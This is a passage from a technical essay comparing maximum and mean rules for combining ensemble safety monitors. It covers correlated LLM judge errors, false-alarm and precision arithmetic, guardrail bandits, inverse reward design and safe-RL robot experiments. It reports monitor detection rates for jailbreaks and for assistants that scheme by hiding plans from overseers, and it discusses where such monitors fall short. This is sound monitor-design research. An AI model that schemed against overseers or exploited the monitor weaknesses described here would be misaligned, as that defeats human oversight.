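Studies of language models suggest that using different models doesn't make errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one, which covered 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that errors become more alike as models become more capable, and that this isn't mainly because harder questions mislead every model.

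Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much this reduces the value of a panel. Their language-model judges chose the better of two responses, and the researchers compared the choices with trusted labels. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, the average of their errors varies as much as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Ten judges with a correlation of 0.206 count as about 3.5. As n grows, the formula approaches 1/ρ, so at this correlation even a thousand judges would count as fewer than five.

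Three leading models from different companies were right about 92% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. The correlation between the errors of a leading model and a small open model was much lower, at about 0.07. Adding a small model to a maximum gate is still less useful than this low correlation suggests, because the small models were right only about two thirds of the time and the gate raises a false alarm whenever any member does.

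Hossain and colleagues also trained two judges from the same base model with different random seeds. The two judges' errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models, and the second seed added only 0.11 to the effective number of judges. Networks trained from scratch may differ more, since these two judges started from the same weights.

The effective number applies to averages and gives the wrong error rates for a maximum. If five members each raise false alarms on 5% of harmless actions, and any two members' scores have a correlation of 0.5, their yes-or-no errors have a correlation of only about 0.20. The formula then gives an effective number of 2.75. That many independent members would raise false alarms on 13% of harmless actions, but the maximum of the five raises them on 16.6%.

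### A penalty on disagreement that grows with the ensemble

The yes-or-no formulas ignore how high the highest prediction is. Suppose the members' predictions for one action are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. After subtracting μ and dividing by σ, all N predictions fall below x with probability Φ(x)^N, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Differentiating gives the density of the maximum, and the expected maximum follows from it:

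expected maximum = μ + c_N·σ, where c_N = N ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

and φ is the standard normal density. The multiplier c_N is 1.16 for five members, 1.54 for ten and 2.25 for fifty. As *Optimizing for Rotisserie Fantasy Basketball* (2025) notes, there is no explicit formula for arbitrary N, but in 1956 Teichroew published precise values for N up to 20. An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, use an approximation to make the mirror-image point about the smallest of several reward estimates.

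On average, then, the maximum is a mean-plus-deviation score whose multiplier depends on the size of the ensemble. Going from five members to ten raises the penalty on disagreement by about a third, even if the new members are no better or worse than the old ones. A threshold chosen for five members is therefore too low for ten. Suppose harmless actions have a mean predicted loss of 1.0 and a spread of 0.5, and the threshold is 2.0. A single member raises a false alarm on 2.3% of harmless actions. The maximum raises one on 10.9% with five members, 20.6% with ten, and 68.4% with fifty.

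The maximum still differs from a mean-plus-deviation score with a multiplier of 1.16, because the number of standard deviations between the maximum and the mean depends on how the members disagree. In the earlier example, the highest prediction was 2.0 standard deviations above the mean for action B and only 1.4 for action C. When one of five members predicts a high risk and the other four agree on a low one, the maximum is exactly two standard deviations above the mean, the largest gap possible with five members. When two members agree on the high risk and three on the low one, the gap is only 1.22 standard deviations.

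When members share errors, the expected maximum exceeds the mean by less. *The graph alignment problem* (2024) writes equally correlated normal variables as the sum of a component common to all and a separate component for each. This implies that the expected maximum is μ + c_N·√(1 − ρ)·σ. For five members, the multiplier on σ falls from 1.16 at zero correlation to 0.82 at a correlation of 0.5 and 0.37 at 0.9. The common component moves every prediction by the same amount, so it shifts the mean and the maximum equally and does not affect how much the members disagree.

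### The same false-alarm rate for both scores

A fair comparison needs a separate threshold for each score. One can choose the two thresholds that give the same false-alarm rate and then count misses. *Detecting Sparse Mixtures* (2015) compares statistical tests this way, using simulation to set the threshold where no convenient formula exists.

If five members' scores on harmless actions are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, their mean has a standard deviation of 1/√5, or 0.447. A threshold of 1.645 × 0.447 = 0.736 on the mean therefore gives a 5% false alarm rate. The maximum stays below t with probability Φ(t)^5, so it needs a threshold of 2.319 for the same rate.

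Now suppose a hazard raises one member's prediction by 4 and leaves the others unchanged. The mean rises by only 0.8, and a gate on the mean catches 55.7% of the harmful actions, compared with 95.6% for a gate on the maximum. To catch as many, the gate on the mean would need a threshold low enough to also flag about 47% of harmless actions.

Suppose instead that the hazard raises every member's prediction by 1.5. The mean also rises by 1.5, which is more than three times its standard deviation, and it catches 95.6% of the harmful actions. The maximum catches only 68.5%, because no single prediction stands out much from ordinary noise. To match the mean, the maximum would need a lower threshold, at which it would flag about 25% of harmless actions.

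The next table covers the cases in between. The hazard adds 2.5 to the prediction of each member that recognises it, and both gates still have a 5% false alarm rate.

| Members that recognise the hazard | Caught by the maximum | Caught by the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 58.9% | 29.9% |
| 2 of 5 | 82.2% | 72.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 92.3% | 95.6% |
| 4 of 5 | 96.7% | 99.8% |
| 5 of 5 | 98.6% | over 99.9% |

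The maximum is better when one or two members recognise the hazard, and the mean is better from three upwards. The crossing point depends on the size of the shift and of the ensemble, but there is a general reason for the pattern. At any given false-alarm rate, the score with the fewest misses is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the members' predictions if the action is harmful divided by their probability if it is harmless. When a hazard shifts all N members by d, this ratio is

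exp(d·Σxᵢ − N·d²/2),

which ranks actions exactly as the mean does. When the hazard shifts one member and nobody knows which, the ratio is the average of exp(d·xᵢ − d²/2) over the members. With a shift of 4, a prediction of 3 contributes almost 3,000 times as much to that average as a prediction of 1, so the highest prediction nearly always decides the ranking. In this model the maximum is close to the best possible score for hazards that only one member can see, and the mean is the best possible score for hazards that all of them see equally well.

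The gap widens with the number of predictions. *The Sparse Poisson Means Model* (2015) tested ways of detecting a signal in up to a million counts. When the signal was spread over many counts, a test based on the largest count had hardly any power, while tests that added up the evidence did best.

A designer rarely knows in advance how many members will detect a new hazard. One compromise is to divide the members into groups, take the maximum within each group and average the results. *DCSO* (Zhao and Hryniewicki, 2018) lists this among the standard ways to combine outlier detectors. It also describes the reverse, which is to average within each group and take the maximum across groups. The second method suits an ensemble with several networks of each type, because averaging reduces the noise within a type and the maximum keeps a warning that comes from only one type.

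Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) made the same comparison with real classifiers in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. They trained five guard models, which judge whether a conversation is safe, and left several kinds of failure out of the training data. They then measured how many of those failures each method caught with a 1% false-alarm rate on ordinary safe conversations. The maximum of the five caught 37.1% on average, slightly fewer than the 38.8% that a single guard model caught. The maximum caught slightly more jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training (48.4% against 46.3%), but fewer cases of scheming, where the assistant hides its plans from its overseers (28.8% against 37.1%).

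Feng and colleagues attribute the result to high correlation among the five guard models, which made the ensemble behave much like one model. They didn't test the mean of the five models' scores, so the experiment shows only that this ensemble's maximum did no better than a single model.

Adding a different kind of evidence worked better. A second score measured how far the guard model's internal activations lay from those produced by safe training examples. Combined with the guard model's score in a weighted sum, it raised the average to 44.8%, but it also flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations translated into Swahili. The 1% false-alarm rate didn't cover these because it counted only familiar conversations. Adding 20 harmless Swahili examples to the detector's training data reduced that figure to 7.6%. Detectors with equal false-alarm rates on one set of cases can therefore have different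 rates on another, and a score that reacts to unfamiliar inputs can raise many more false alarms in use than in testing.

### When harm is rare

Even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms when nearly every action is harmless. Precision, the share of alarms that are genuine, makes this visible. If a fraction h of actions is harmful and the gate detects a fraction d of those, then

precision = d·h / (d·h + a·(1 − h)).

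*StepShield* (2026), a test of monitors for agents that exceed their instructions, applies this formula to a set in which 8.1% of cases are harmful. A language-model judge with 95.4% detection and 5.6% false alarms has a precision of about 60%. A pattern-matching guard with 86% detection and 78% false alarms has a precision of 8.9%. If only one action in a thousand were harmful, the language-model judge's precision would fall to 1.7%.

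Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are harmful, and each of five independent members detects 70% of harmful actions and falsely flags 2% of harmless ones. The table compares one member with gates that require different numbers of members to agree.

| Rule | Harmful actions caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One member | 7.0 | 200 | 3.4% |
| Any of five (the maximum) | 10.0 | 960 | 1.0% |
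| At least two of five | 9.7 | 38 | 20% |
| At least three of five | 8.4 | 0.8 | 92% |

Compared with one member, the maximum catches about three more harmful actions and raises 760 more false alarms, or roughly 255 for each extra harm it prevents. By the rule given earlier, that is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 255 times as bad as a false alarm, which is true for some hazards. But requiring two members to agree catches nearly as many harmful actions as the maximum and raises far fewer false alarms than even a single member, because independent false alarms rarely coincide. *An Efficient Method for Evaluating the Feasibility of Spaceborne SAR* similarly looks for the required number of detections that finds the most ships while keeping the overall false-alarm rate below that of a single trial.

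These figures assume that the members are independent and that each has a 70% chance of detecting every harmful action. Without independence, false alarms coincide more often and the voting rules lose much of their advantage. Suppose instead that each member is a specialist, with a 70% chance of detecting each of two harmful actions, and treats the other eight as if they were harmless. The maximum then catches 7.2 of the ten, again with 960 false alarms. The rule that requires two members catches about 0.55, because the second alarm has to be accidental. One specialist alone catches about 1.6. In this ensemble, only the maximum, or a score close to it, detects most of the harm, although fewer than 1% of its alarms are genuine.

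### When a task has many steps

An agent's task may involve dozens of actions, and the gate checks each one. If each harmless step has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 steps is 1 − 0.99^50, or 39.5%. This is the same formula as for N members, with steps in place of members. A maximum over five independent members, each with a 1% rate, has 250 chances to raise a false alarm over those 50 steps, and it raises at least one in 91.9% of harmless tasks.

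To keep that share at 5%, each member could flag only about 0.02% of harmless steps. Under the normal model, a member that detected 70% of harmful actions at a 1% false-alarm rate would detect only about 25% at this stricter setting. The maximum of the five would detect about 76%, compared with 99.8% when each member had a 1% false-alarm rate.

Repeated checks also help catch hazards that develop gradually. If a gate has a 30% chance of detecting a problem at each step, and the problem is visible for five steps before it does damage, the gate has an 83% chance of detecting it in time, assuming the checks are independent. The gate has only one chance to catch a single irreversible action, such as deleting the only copy of a file.

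False alarms at successive steps are rarely independent, because the same application, file or instruction stays in view throughout the task. If a single member has a 1% false alarm rate at each step, a 50-step task has 0.5 false alarms on average regardless of correlation, but correlation concentrates them in fewer tasks. If false alarms are independent, 39.5% of tasks have at least one. If they are fully correlated, 1% of tasks have one at every step, and the agent can't do those tasks if the gate blocks what it flags.

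## Tests in small worlds where the true danger is known

In a small simulated world, the researcher sets each action's true probability of harm and can therefore count misses and false alarms exactly. Outside a simulation, nobody knows that probability. An observer sees only whether harm followed, and only for actions the gate allowed.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their 2024 guardrail on a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of several options, called arms, and receives a random reward from it. Each of the ten arms has up to ten features, which the agent can see. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features count, and an arm's average reward is the number of its features that count. Each pull adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Every episode has new arms and a new hidden list.

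Each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists serves as a theory. The agent starts with equal weights on all of them and updates the weights after each pull. It chooses arms at random but favours those with high expected reward. It is about 2.7 times as likely to choose one arm as another whose expected reward is 2 points lower.

Harm occurs when a reward exceeds a fixed limit, which makes the bandit explode and ends the episode. The limit is the expected average reward of the best arm, about 4.1, so pursuing reward leads the agent towards the dangerous arms. Bengio and colleagues chose this setup to imitate a conflict between profit and safety. An episode lasts at most 25 steps and ends early if the guardrail blocks all ten arms.

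They compared four guardrails, each of which blocks an arm when its estimated chance of explosion exceeds a threshold C:

- a "cheating" guardrail that uses the true list;
- the weighted average over all theories, which is the mean score;
- the maximum over the plausible set, for several values of α;
- the prediction of whichever theory has the largest product of weight and predicted harm. The theorem behind this rule assumes independent data, which the bandit does not provide.

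Over 10,000 episodes, the maximum's results depended strongly on α. It rarely blocked an arm when α was close to 1, and the agent often died. With α close to 0, it blocked almost every arm, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward, even at the higher thresholds; the fourth guardrail was about as conservative. At intermediate values of α, the maximum performed much like the mean, sometimes with more deaths and less reward and sometimes the opposite.

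With the mean guardrail, the agent never died when the threshold C was small. At larger thresholds it died often and generally earned less than with the cheating guardrail. Even with the cheating guardrail, the agent died often at C = 0.1, because taking a 10% risk 25 times leaves only a 7% chance of surviving.

The maximum therefore had no consistent advantage here, and lowering the threshold on the mean was enough to prevent deaths. But the test favoured the mean, because the researchers drew the hidden list uniformly and so the agent's uniform starting weights were correct. The main argument for the maximum is that these weights may be wrong.

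### Why the guarantee blocks nearly every arm

With 1,024 equally weighted theories, a 95% guarantee requires α below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, so theories with hardly any support stay in the plausible set.

The effect is easiest to calculate for the first step, with C at 0.1. Every theory is still in the set, including the one in which every feature adds to the reward. Under that theory, an arm with three features has an average reward of 3 and a 13% chance of exceeding the limit of 4.1. The maximum therefore blocks every arm with three or more features, while the mean blocks only those with five or more.

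The table counts an arm as dangerous if its true risk is above 10%.

| First step, C = 0.1 | Maximum | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| All arms that the gate blocks | 94.5% | 62.3% |
| Acceptable arms that the gate blocks | 90% | 43% |
| Dangerous arms that the gate allows | 0% | 17% |
| Episodes that end before the first pull | 57% | 0.9% |

At this stage, this difference between the scores is only a difference in threshold. Both scores rise with the number of features, so they rank the arms identically. A threshold of 1% on the mean would block the same arms as a threshold of 10% on the maximum. The rankings can diverge only once the agent has pulled some arms.

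Caution then limits what the agent can learn. Suppose that the guardrail allows only one arm and that this arm has two features. However many times the agent pulls it, the agent learns only how many of those two features produce reward. Theories with the same number keep equal weights forever, and in some of them all eight other features produce reward. Any arm with at least three of those eight remains blocked, because the agent could get the evidence to clear it only by pulling blocked arms.

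*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) proves a related result for an agent that can act or abstain and whose rewards are unbounded. Caution is necessary because a single careless trial on an unfamiliar input can have an infinite expected loss. But if every input is far from past experience, the best strategy is to abstain every time. Bengio and colleagues suggest a solution similar to Cohen and Hutter's, in which a mentor demonstrates harmless behaviour.

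Even an agent that can pull any arm would need many pulls to discard a slightly mistaken theory. Suppose an arm has a true average reward of 2 and a true risk of 1.7%. A theory that wrongly counts one more of the arm's features as adding to the reward puts the risk at 13%, which is enough to block the arm. Once the true theory has nearly all the weight, the mistaken one leaves the set only when the odds against it reach about 20,000 to 1. Each pull of an arm with the disputed feature typically multiplies those odds by about 1.65, so this takes around 20 such pulls, and the whole episode has 25 pulls.

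### How often the bound held

In a separate run of 10,000 episodes, the agent chose arms uniformly at random, with no blocking and no explosions. Bengio and colleagues recorded how often the maximum was at least as high as the true risk. The theorem guarantees a frequency of at least 1 − 1,024α, which is 95% when α is 0.05/1,024 and 49% when α is 0.0005. When α is above about 0.001, the bound is negative and guarantees nothing. The observed frequency was well above the bound for larger α.

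However, when α was large, the maximum usually underestimated the danger of arms with a true risk of 0.5. The high overall frequency came from the less dangerous arms. A bound can therefore hold for most actions but fail for most of the dangerous ones that a gate is meant to stop, so a designer should check it separately on those.

The small size of the plausible set probably explains part of this failure. With α at 0.1 and equal starting weights, the rule includes only ten of the 1,024 theories, and an arbitrary tie-break decides which ten. The true theory has about a 1% chance of being one of them.

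### Lava that the designer left out

An earlier experiment applied the worst-case rule to uncertainty about what the designer wants. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) studied a robot whose designer writes a reward function for a map of dirt, grass and targets. After deployment, the robot encounters lava, which the designer never considered. The paper's method treats the written reward as evidence about the intended one.

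A candidate reward function is a list of weights w, one for each type of terrain, and the reward for a route is w·φ, where φ counts the cells of each type along it. The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in training:

P(written reward | w) ∝ exp(β · w·φ̃).

Here φ̃ is the average count for a robot that follows the written reward on the training map, and β expresses how competent the designer is. The training map has no lava, so the lava count in φ̃ is zero and the weight on lava doesn't affect this probability. The posterior for that weight therefore equals the prior.

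Planning for the average reward is the same as planning with the average weights. If the prior for the lava weight is symmetric around zero, the average lava weight is zero, and the robot drives through lava whenever that is the shortest way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead drew a sample of weight lists from the posterior and chose the route whose lowest reward across the sample was highest. At least one list in the sample usually gives lava a large penalty, so the robot goes around it.

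The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps had 5% lava. The measure was the number of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell. When each terrain had its own feature, the worst-case planner reliably avoided the lava. When one sensor read a lava cell as grass and another read it as a target, the planner headed for the target on which both sensors agreed, and it did better than a robot that took the written reward literally.

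In a harder version, no feature marked lava, and the robot received 50 noisy numbers for each cell. The results were almost as good when the designer fitted the reward directly to those numbers, but much worse for every method when a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier was likely to mistake at least one lava cell for a target. The worst-case planner did worse because its candidate rewards were linear and had to both account for behaviour that depended on the classifier's labels and represent the uncertainty.

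### Choosing the worst case by route or by step

The planner can look for the worst reward function once for the whole route, or separately at each step. The two rules choose the route that maximises

- by route: min over w of Σ w·φ(sₜ)
- by step: Σ of min over w of w·φ(sₜ)

where sₜ is the robot's position at step t. Suppose that a route crosses two unfamiliar cells, X and Y. One candidate gives X a reward of −5 and Y a reward of +5, and another gives the reverse. The worst total for the route is 0 under either candidate. Taken step by step, it is −10, which neither candidate predicts. If a detour costs 2, the first rule crosses the cells and the second takes the detour.

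The step-by-step rule is more pessimistic than any single reward function, yet it was substantially more robust in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' preliminary tests, which they suspect was because their sample was small. With five unfamiliar terrains, ten sampled reward functions, and an even chance that each function penalises each terrain, there is a 27% chance that some function penalises all five, but a more than 99% chance that every terrain is penalised by at least one function. Choosing the worst case at each step therefore makes up for a sample too small to include a function that penalises every terrain.

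Worst-case planning also depends on which option is scored as zero. Suppose moving is worth 4 more than staying under one candidate and 1 less under another. If staying is scored as zero, the worst case for moving is −1, so the robot stays. If moving is scored as zero, the worst case for staying is −4, so the robot moves. Averaging avoids this problem because adding the same constant to both options under any one candidate doesn't change which has the higher mean.

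Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points. The first assigns zero reward to the starting position, which makes the robot stay put when it is very uncertain. The second assigns zero reward to the average features of the training map, which makes the robot try to reproduce what it would have encountered there. The third compares each route with all other available routes under the same reward function. The training average worked best. They attribute this to the similarity between the training and test maps, and expect the best choice to vary with the situation.

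### Avoiding gold as well as lava

The planner is too cautious when something new is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that it would avoid a giant pot of gold just as it avoids lava, because some plausible reward function penalises anything the designer never mentioned. Their experiment could not measure this excess caution because the only unfamiliar terrain was harmful. They scored each method by how often the robot entered that terrain, so a robot that never moved would have received a perfect score.

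They expected that asking the designer further questions would be the best remedy. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) combines cautious planning with an active version of inverse reward design in a 12-by-12 gridworld. It also penalizes the robot for each step, which encourages shorter routes.

Feedback can also correct pessimism. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) presents a repair method that normally assumes the written reward is too optimistic, and tests it on rewards that break this assumption. In one gridworld, the written reward penalises visits to some tomato cells, although the true reward is positive for all of them. In a pandemic simulation with another altered reward, repair still needed less data than learning a reward from scratch. Repair depends on someone noticing that the penalty is wrong, which is harder if the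 robot never goes near the tomatoes.

### Small worlds that include the truth by design

The bandit's 1,024 theories include every possible hidden list, so the true one is always among them. Results from such a world can't show whether the models a network learns in practice include anything close to the truth. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example of how easily a set of models can leave the truth out. If the robot received each terrain's colour as red, green and blue values, probably no linear reward function of those values would represent what the designer wants. The worst case over all such functions could then miss the danger entirely.

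In a small world, researchers can at least check whether an approximate method preserves the uncertainty it should. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) runs this check on a nine-cell grid, with a goal worth 100 and a hazard worth −30. Its new method and an older one, AVRIL, both estimate the rewards from five demonstrations. The grid is small enough for a slower method to sample from the true posterior, and both methods can be compared with those samples.

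For five of the nine cells, AVRIL's standard deviation was below 0.2 when it should have been between 40 and 64. A penalty of two standard deviations would therefore have been less than 0.4 instead of at least 80, and a robot using it would have behaved almost the same as one that used the mean. Raising one setting from 0.2 to 0.5 reduced the deviation below 0.001 in eight cells, while lowering the setting to 0.1 essentially restored the prior. The new method's estimates roughly matched the true means and variances. The new method's developers made the comparison, but the sampled posterior doesn't depend on either method.

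## Tests with simulated robots and vehicles

A robot's situation is too complex for a designer to list every theory of what might go wrong, so the members of the ensemble are neural networks that learn from experience to predict harm. In simulation, researchers can let a robot fail thousands of times and compare the results of different rules.

### Three ways to veto an action

In 2017, Eysenbach and colleagues compared the maximum and the mean directly. Their pessimistic rule, which corresponds to the maximum, blocked an action if the lowest estimate of how well the robot could recover from it fell below a limit. The realist rule used the average estimate, and the optimistic rule used the highest.

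If the robot got stuck anyway, it needed a "hard" reset, which on a real robot would require a person to step in. A hard reset usually indicates a miss, in which the ensemble allowed an action the robot couldn't undo. A false alarm occurs when the ensemble blocks an action the robot could have undone.

The researchers first tested the robot in a gridworld where some cells trapped it permanently. Raising the limit from 0 to 0.4 cut hard resets by 78% without increasing the number of steps needed to solve the task. Of the three rules, only the optimistic one let the robot explore efficiently. With the realist and pessimistic rules, the robot failed to solve the task at higher limits. As in the bandit experiment, caution kept the agent from learning which actions were safe.

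This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the rule from the effect of the threshold. At any given threshold, the pessimistic rule vetoes everything the realist rule does, and the realist rule vetoes everything the optimistic rule does, so the pessimistic rule is bound to explore less. A fairer test would set each rule's threshold so that all three led to the same number of hard resets, and then compare how quickly the robots learned.

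In simulations with continuous movement, the rule for combining the ensemble's predictions made relatively little difference to the number of hard resets or the final reward. These tasks included an arm that could knock a puck out of reach and two running robots that could fall off a cliff. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that the ensemble helped mostly by making predictions less biased in unfamiliar positions, rather than through the combining rule. They add that networks may generalise better across continuous positions than the table of values used in the gridworld.

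The settings may have hidden a difference between the three rules. The default limit was 10 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the rules disagree only when some members are below the limit and others are above it. If most safe actions scored far above 10, all three rules would have allowed them. The reported results are also medians over the training runs that solved the task, so a run in which caution prevented learning would not have counted, though most experiments had no failed runs. In the puck task, raising the limit to 80 reduced hard resets by 33% with almost no loss of reward.

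Eysenbach and colleagues also varied the size of the ensemble from 1 to 50 in the puck task. A single network failed to learn the task and still needed many hard resets. Larger ensembles needed slightly fewer resets. The paper's text reports no effect on reward, although the figure's caption reports an increase.

These experiments used the pessimistic rule by default, so adding members made the rule stricter as well as making the ensemble less dependent on the errors of any one network. If the members' errors were independent and normally distributed, the lowest of 50 estimates would be about 2.25 standard deviations below the mean. Such a penalty could easily have stopped the robot from exploring, but reward did not fall. The members may have agreed closely, or their estimates may have been far above the limit.

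### Adding a multiple of the disagreement

Kahn and colleagues used the mean-plus-deviation score to teach their quadrotor and model car to avoid obstacles. They multiplied this cautious estimate of collision probability by the square of the vehicle's speed and added the result to the penalty for falling behind on the task. High disagreement among the predictors therefore made the vehicle slow down rather than stop, and its early collisions were gentle enough to learn from.

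The simulated quadrotor had to fly past a cylinder at 0.5 metres per second, using a small camera image and an ensemble of 50 networks. Without the disagreement term, it reached nearly the desired speed but crashed at high speed during training. Adding the term lowered the speed of the crashes, but weighting it too heavily kept the quadrotor from reaching the desired speed.

Kahn and colleagues then asked whether the disagreement term helped because it contained information or only because it made the vehicle more cautious. They replaced the term with the same constant for every action, which leaves the order of the actions' collision risks unchanged and is therefore much like using the mean with a lower threshold. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 did not improve safety and made the quadrotor worse at its task. A constant of 100 made it much safer but also much worse at the task. Raising the penalty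 for collisions, which is how one would give misses more weight under the cost rule, did not make training safer.

This is good evidence that disagreement can do something that a lower threshold on the mean can't. But the evidence comes from one simple simulated task, and the constants tested were so far apart that a value between 10 and 100 might have worked better. The experiment tested mean plus deviation rather than the maximum, and the two scores can rank actions differently.

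The real quadrotor used only five networks, because it had to decide quickly, and its risk score multiplied their disagreement by 2. If we ignore the extra variation from randomly switching off parts of each network, this score is at least as high as the maximum of the five. A human pilot took over whenever a crash was imminent, and each takeover counted as a collision. Over five training runs per setting, the cautious quadrotor had far fewer collisions than the one without the disagreement term, especially at high speed. It also took longer to approach its target speed of 1.6 metres per second and never did as well as the other. Kahn and colleagues suggest that it either got stuck in a poor strategy or overestimated its uncertainty.

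The model car used a multiple of 1. It had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 metres per second and reached similar speeds, but the researchers trained it only twice with each setting. By the end of training, the car completed almost 70% of its drives without a collision whether or not it used the disagreement term.

Lütjens, Everett and How (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates*, extended the method to moving obstacles such as pedestrians. Five networks each made 20 predictions with different parts switched off, which gave 100 predictions for each of 11 possible movements. The simulated vehicle chose the movement with the lowest value of

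200 × variance + 25 × mean collision probability + 2 × time to goal.

Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so doubling the disagreement quadruples its penalty. In the earlier example, the mean alone gives a collision cost of 3.3 for action B and 4.0 for action C. Adding the variance term raises B's cost to 14.3 and leaves C's at about 4.0. Like the maximum, this score reverses the order of the two actions. Unlike Kahn and colleagues, the researchers did not multiply the uncertainty by speed, because slowing down can be unsafe, for instance on a motorway.

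The vehicle learned from clean observations and was then tested with four faults: added noise, missing observations, hidden velocities and hidden positions. Average disagreement rose from 0.36 in familiar conditions to between 0.82 and 2.41 with the faults. Under three of the faults, the vehicle had fewer collisions than an identical one without the variance term. With missing observations, the two had about the same number of collisions, but the vehicle without the term took longer to reach its goal.

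The method did not detect every change that a person would consider important. When the researchers replaced cooperative pedestrians with ones who made no effort to avoid the vehicle, disagreement among the networks did not increase significantly. They suggest that the networks may have handled these pedestrians correctly, since cooperative pedestrians also walk in straight lines when they are far away. Or the networks may all have been overconfident, in which case neither the maximum nor a disagreement penalty would have raised an alarm.

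### Why predicted costs come out too low

There is another reason to use a cautious score when a robot learns under a safety limit. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) shows that the robot can systematically underestimate costs even if each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. The robot looks for actions with low predicted cost, so it tends to find those whose cost it has underestimated.

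Suppose five actions all have a true future cost of 10, and the errors in their estimates are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. The lowest of the five estimates is 7.7 on average, so a robot that chooses the action with the lowest estimate underestimates its cost by an average of 2.3. The robot also uses its estimates for later positions to learn the costs of earlier ones, so the error can accumulate.

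An error of this sort is more harmful in a predicted cost than in a predicted reward. Errors in predicted reward may not matter if the actions are still ranked correctly, but a cost limit requires comparing the predicted total with a fixed number. The method that Wu and colleagues studied gives cost more weight when the prediction exceeds the limit and less weight when it does not. If the true cost is just above the limit but the prediction is just below it, the robot becomes less careful when it should become more careful.

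Researchers replaced each cost estimate with the mean of several networks' estimates plus k standard deviations. On two example tasks, a standard method badly underestimated costs and exceeded the limit. With k set to 2, the estimates were usually above the true costs, and the robot kept to the limit better. It also rejected some strategies that were within the limit, which left it fewer to choose from.

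A fixed safety margin on the mean could correct an underestimate of constant size, but a margin based on disagreement can shrink as the robot collects data and the networks come to agree. Wu and colleagues added a second technique that keeps the robot close to a good strategy, so that it gathers data and shrinks the margin where this matters most. The combined method needed a k of only 0.5 on the two tasks, and its performance fluctuated much less than that of the cautious estimate alone. By comparison, the maximum of five independent members adds 1.16 standard deviations on average and has no multiplier to reduce. The shrinking margin is appropriate only if agreement means that the networks have become accurate, and Young's results show that it does not always mean this.

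### Being cautious without preventing learning

In several of these experiments, caution during training left the robot with a poor strategy. Lütjens and colleagues trained a vehicle to reach a goal behind a nearby obstacle. With a constant penalty on uncertainty, it learned so little about ways around the obstacle that 80% of runs ended in a collision. They solved this by rewarding uncertainty at first and gradually turning the reward into a penalty, so the vehicle tried unfamiliar movements early in training and avoided them later.

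*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) describes a gridworld with two paths to a goal. The short path usually carries a small safety penalty, but a guard occasionally appears and makes the penalty very large. The long path carries a fixed penalty within the safety limit. A robot that judged each path by its worst outcomes should have taken the long one, but when the guard was rare enough, it took neither. McCarthy and colleagues think the robot overestimated the long path's penalty and explored too cautiously to correct the estimate.

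This robot was cautious about chance outcomes rather than disagreement between models. The remedy also used an ensemble, but disagreement lowered the estimate, whereas taking the maximum raises it. While exploring, the robot subtracted a multiple of the members' disagreement from the predicted cost of each path. The strategy it was learning remained cautious, and the robot found the long path.

Exploring in this way is easy to justify in a simulation, where a crash does no damage. On a real robot, the optimistic phase would cause some of the harm that the cautious strategy is meant to prevent. Making early mistakes at low speed, as Kahn and colleagues do, is more practical, but it works only for hazards that have a mild form.

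### A maximum checked against a budget

*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) uses the maximum itself. Its shield, Q-Barrier, protects an agent that has finished training and adapts to a new task only by using its recent history. Each attempt at the task, or episode, has a cost budget. Before every step, four networks called cost critics predict how much cost the agent will incur in the rest of the episode if it takes a given action. The shield compares the highest prediction with the remaining budget.

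The shield makes risky actions less likely instead of blocking them. If the highest prediction for an action exceeds the allowance, the shield multiplies the action's weight by exp(−excess). With an allowance of 5, an action whose highest prediction is 4 keeps its full weight, while one with 7 keeps e⁻², or about 14%. The agent then picks an action at random according to these weights. It considers every action if there are only a few, and otherwise eight sampled from its usual policy.

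The shield compares the risk score with an allowance of 1.25 or 1.5 times the remaining budget, depending on the benchmark. The pessimistic score therefore partly offsets the lenient allowance. A shield that used the mean with a smaller allowance might make many of the same choices.

Kwon and colleagues tested the shield on five benchmarks. In SafeDarkRoom, the agent moves around a grid and sees only its own position, so it must find the goal and the hazards by trial and error. SafetyPoint and SafetyCar are similar tasks for simulated robots. In these three benchmarks, goals and obstacles were mostly near the centre during training and near the edges during testing. SafetyAnt and SafetyHalfCheetah use simulated walking and running robots, tested at target speeds not used in training. The table compares the shielded agent's results with those of SCARED, the same kind of agent without the shield,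 averaged over a range of budgets.

| Benchmark | Change in return | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|
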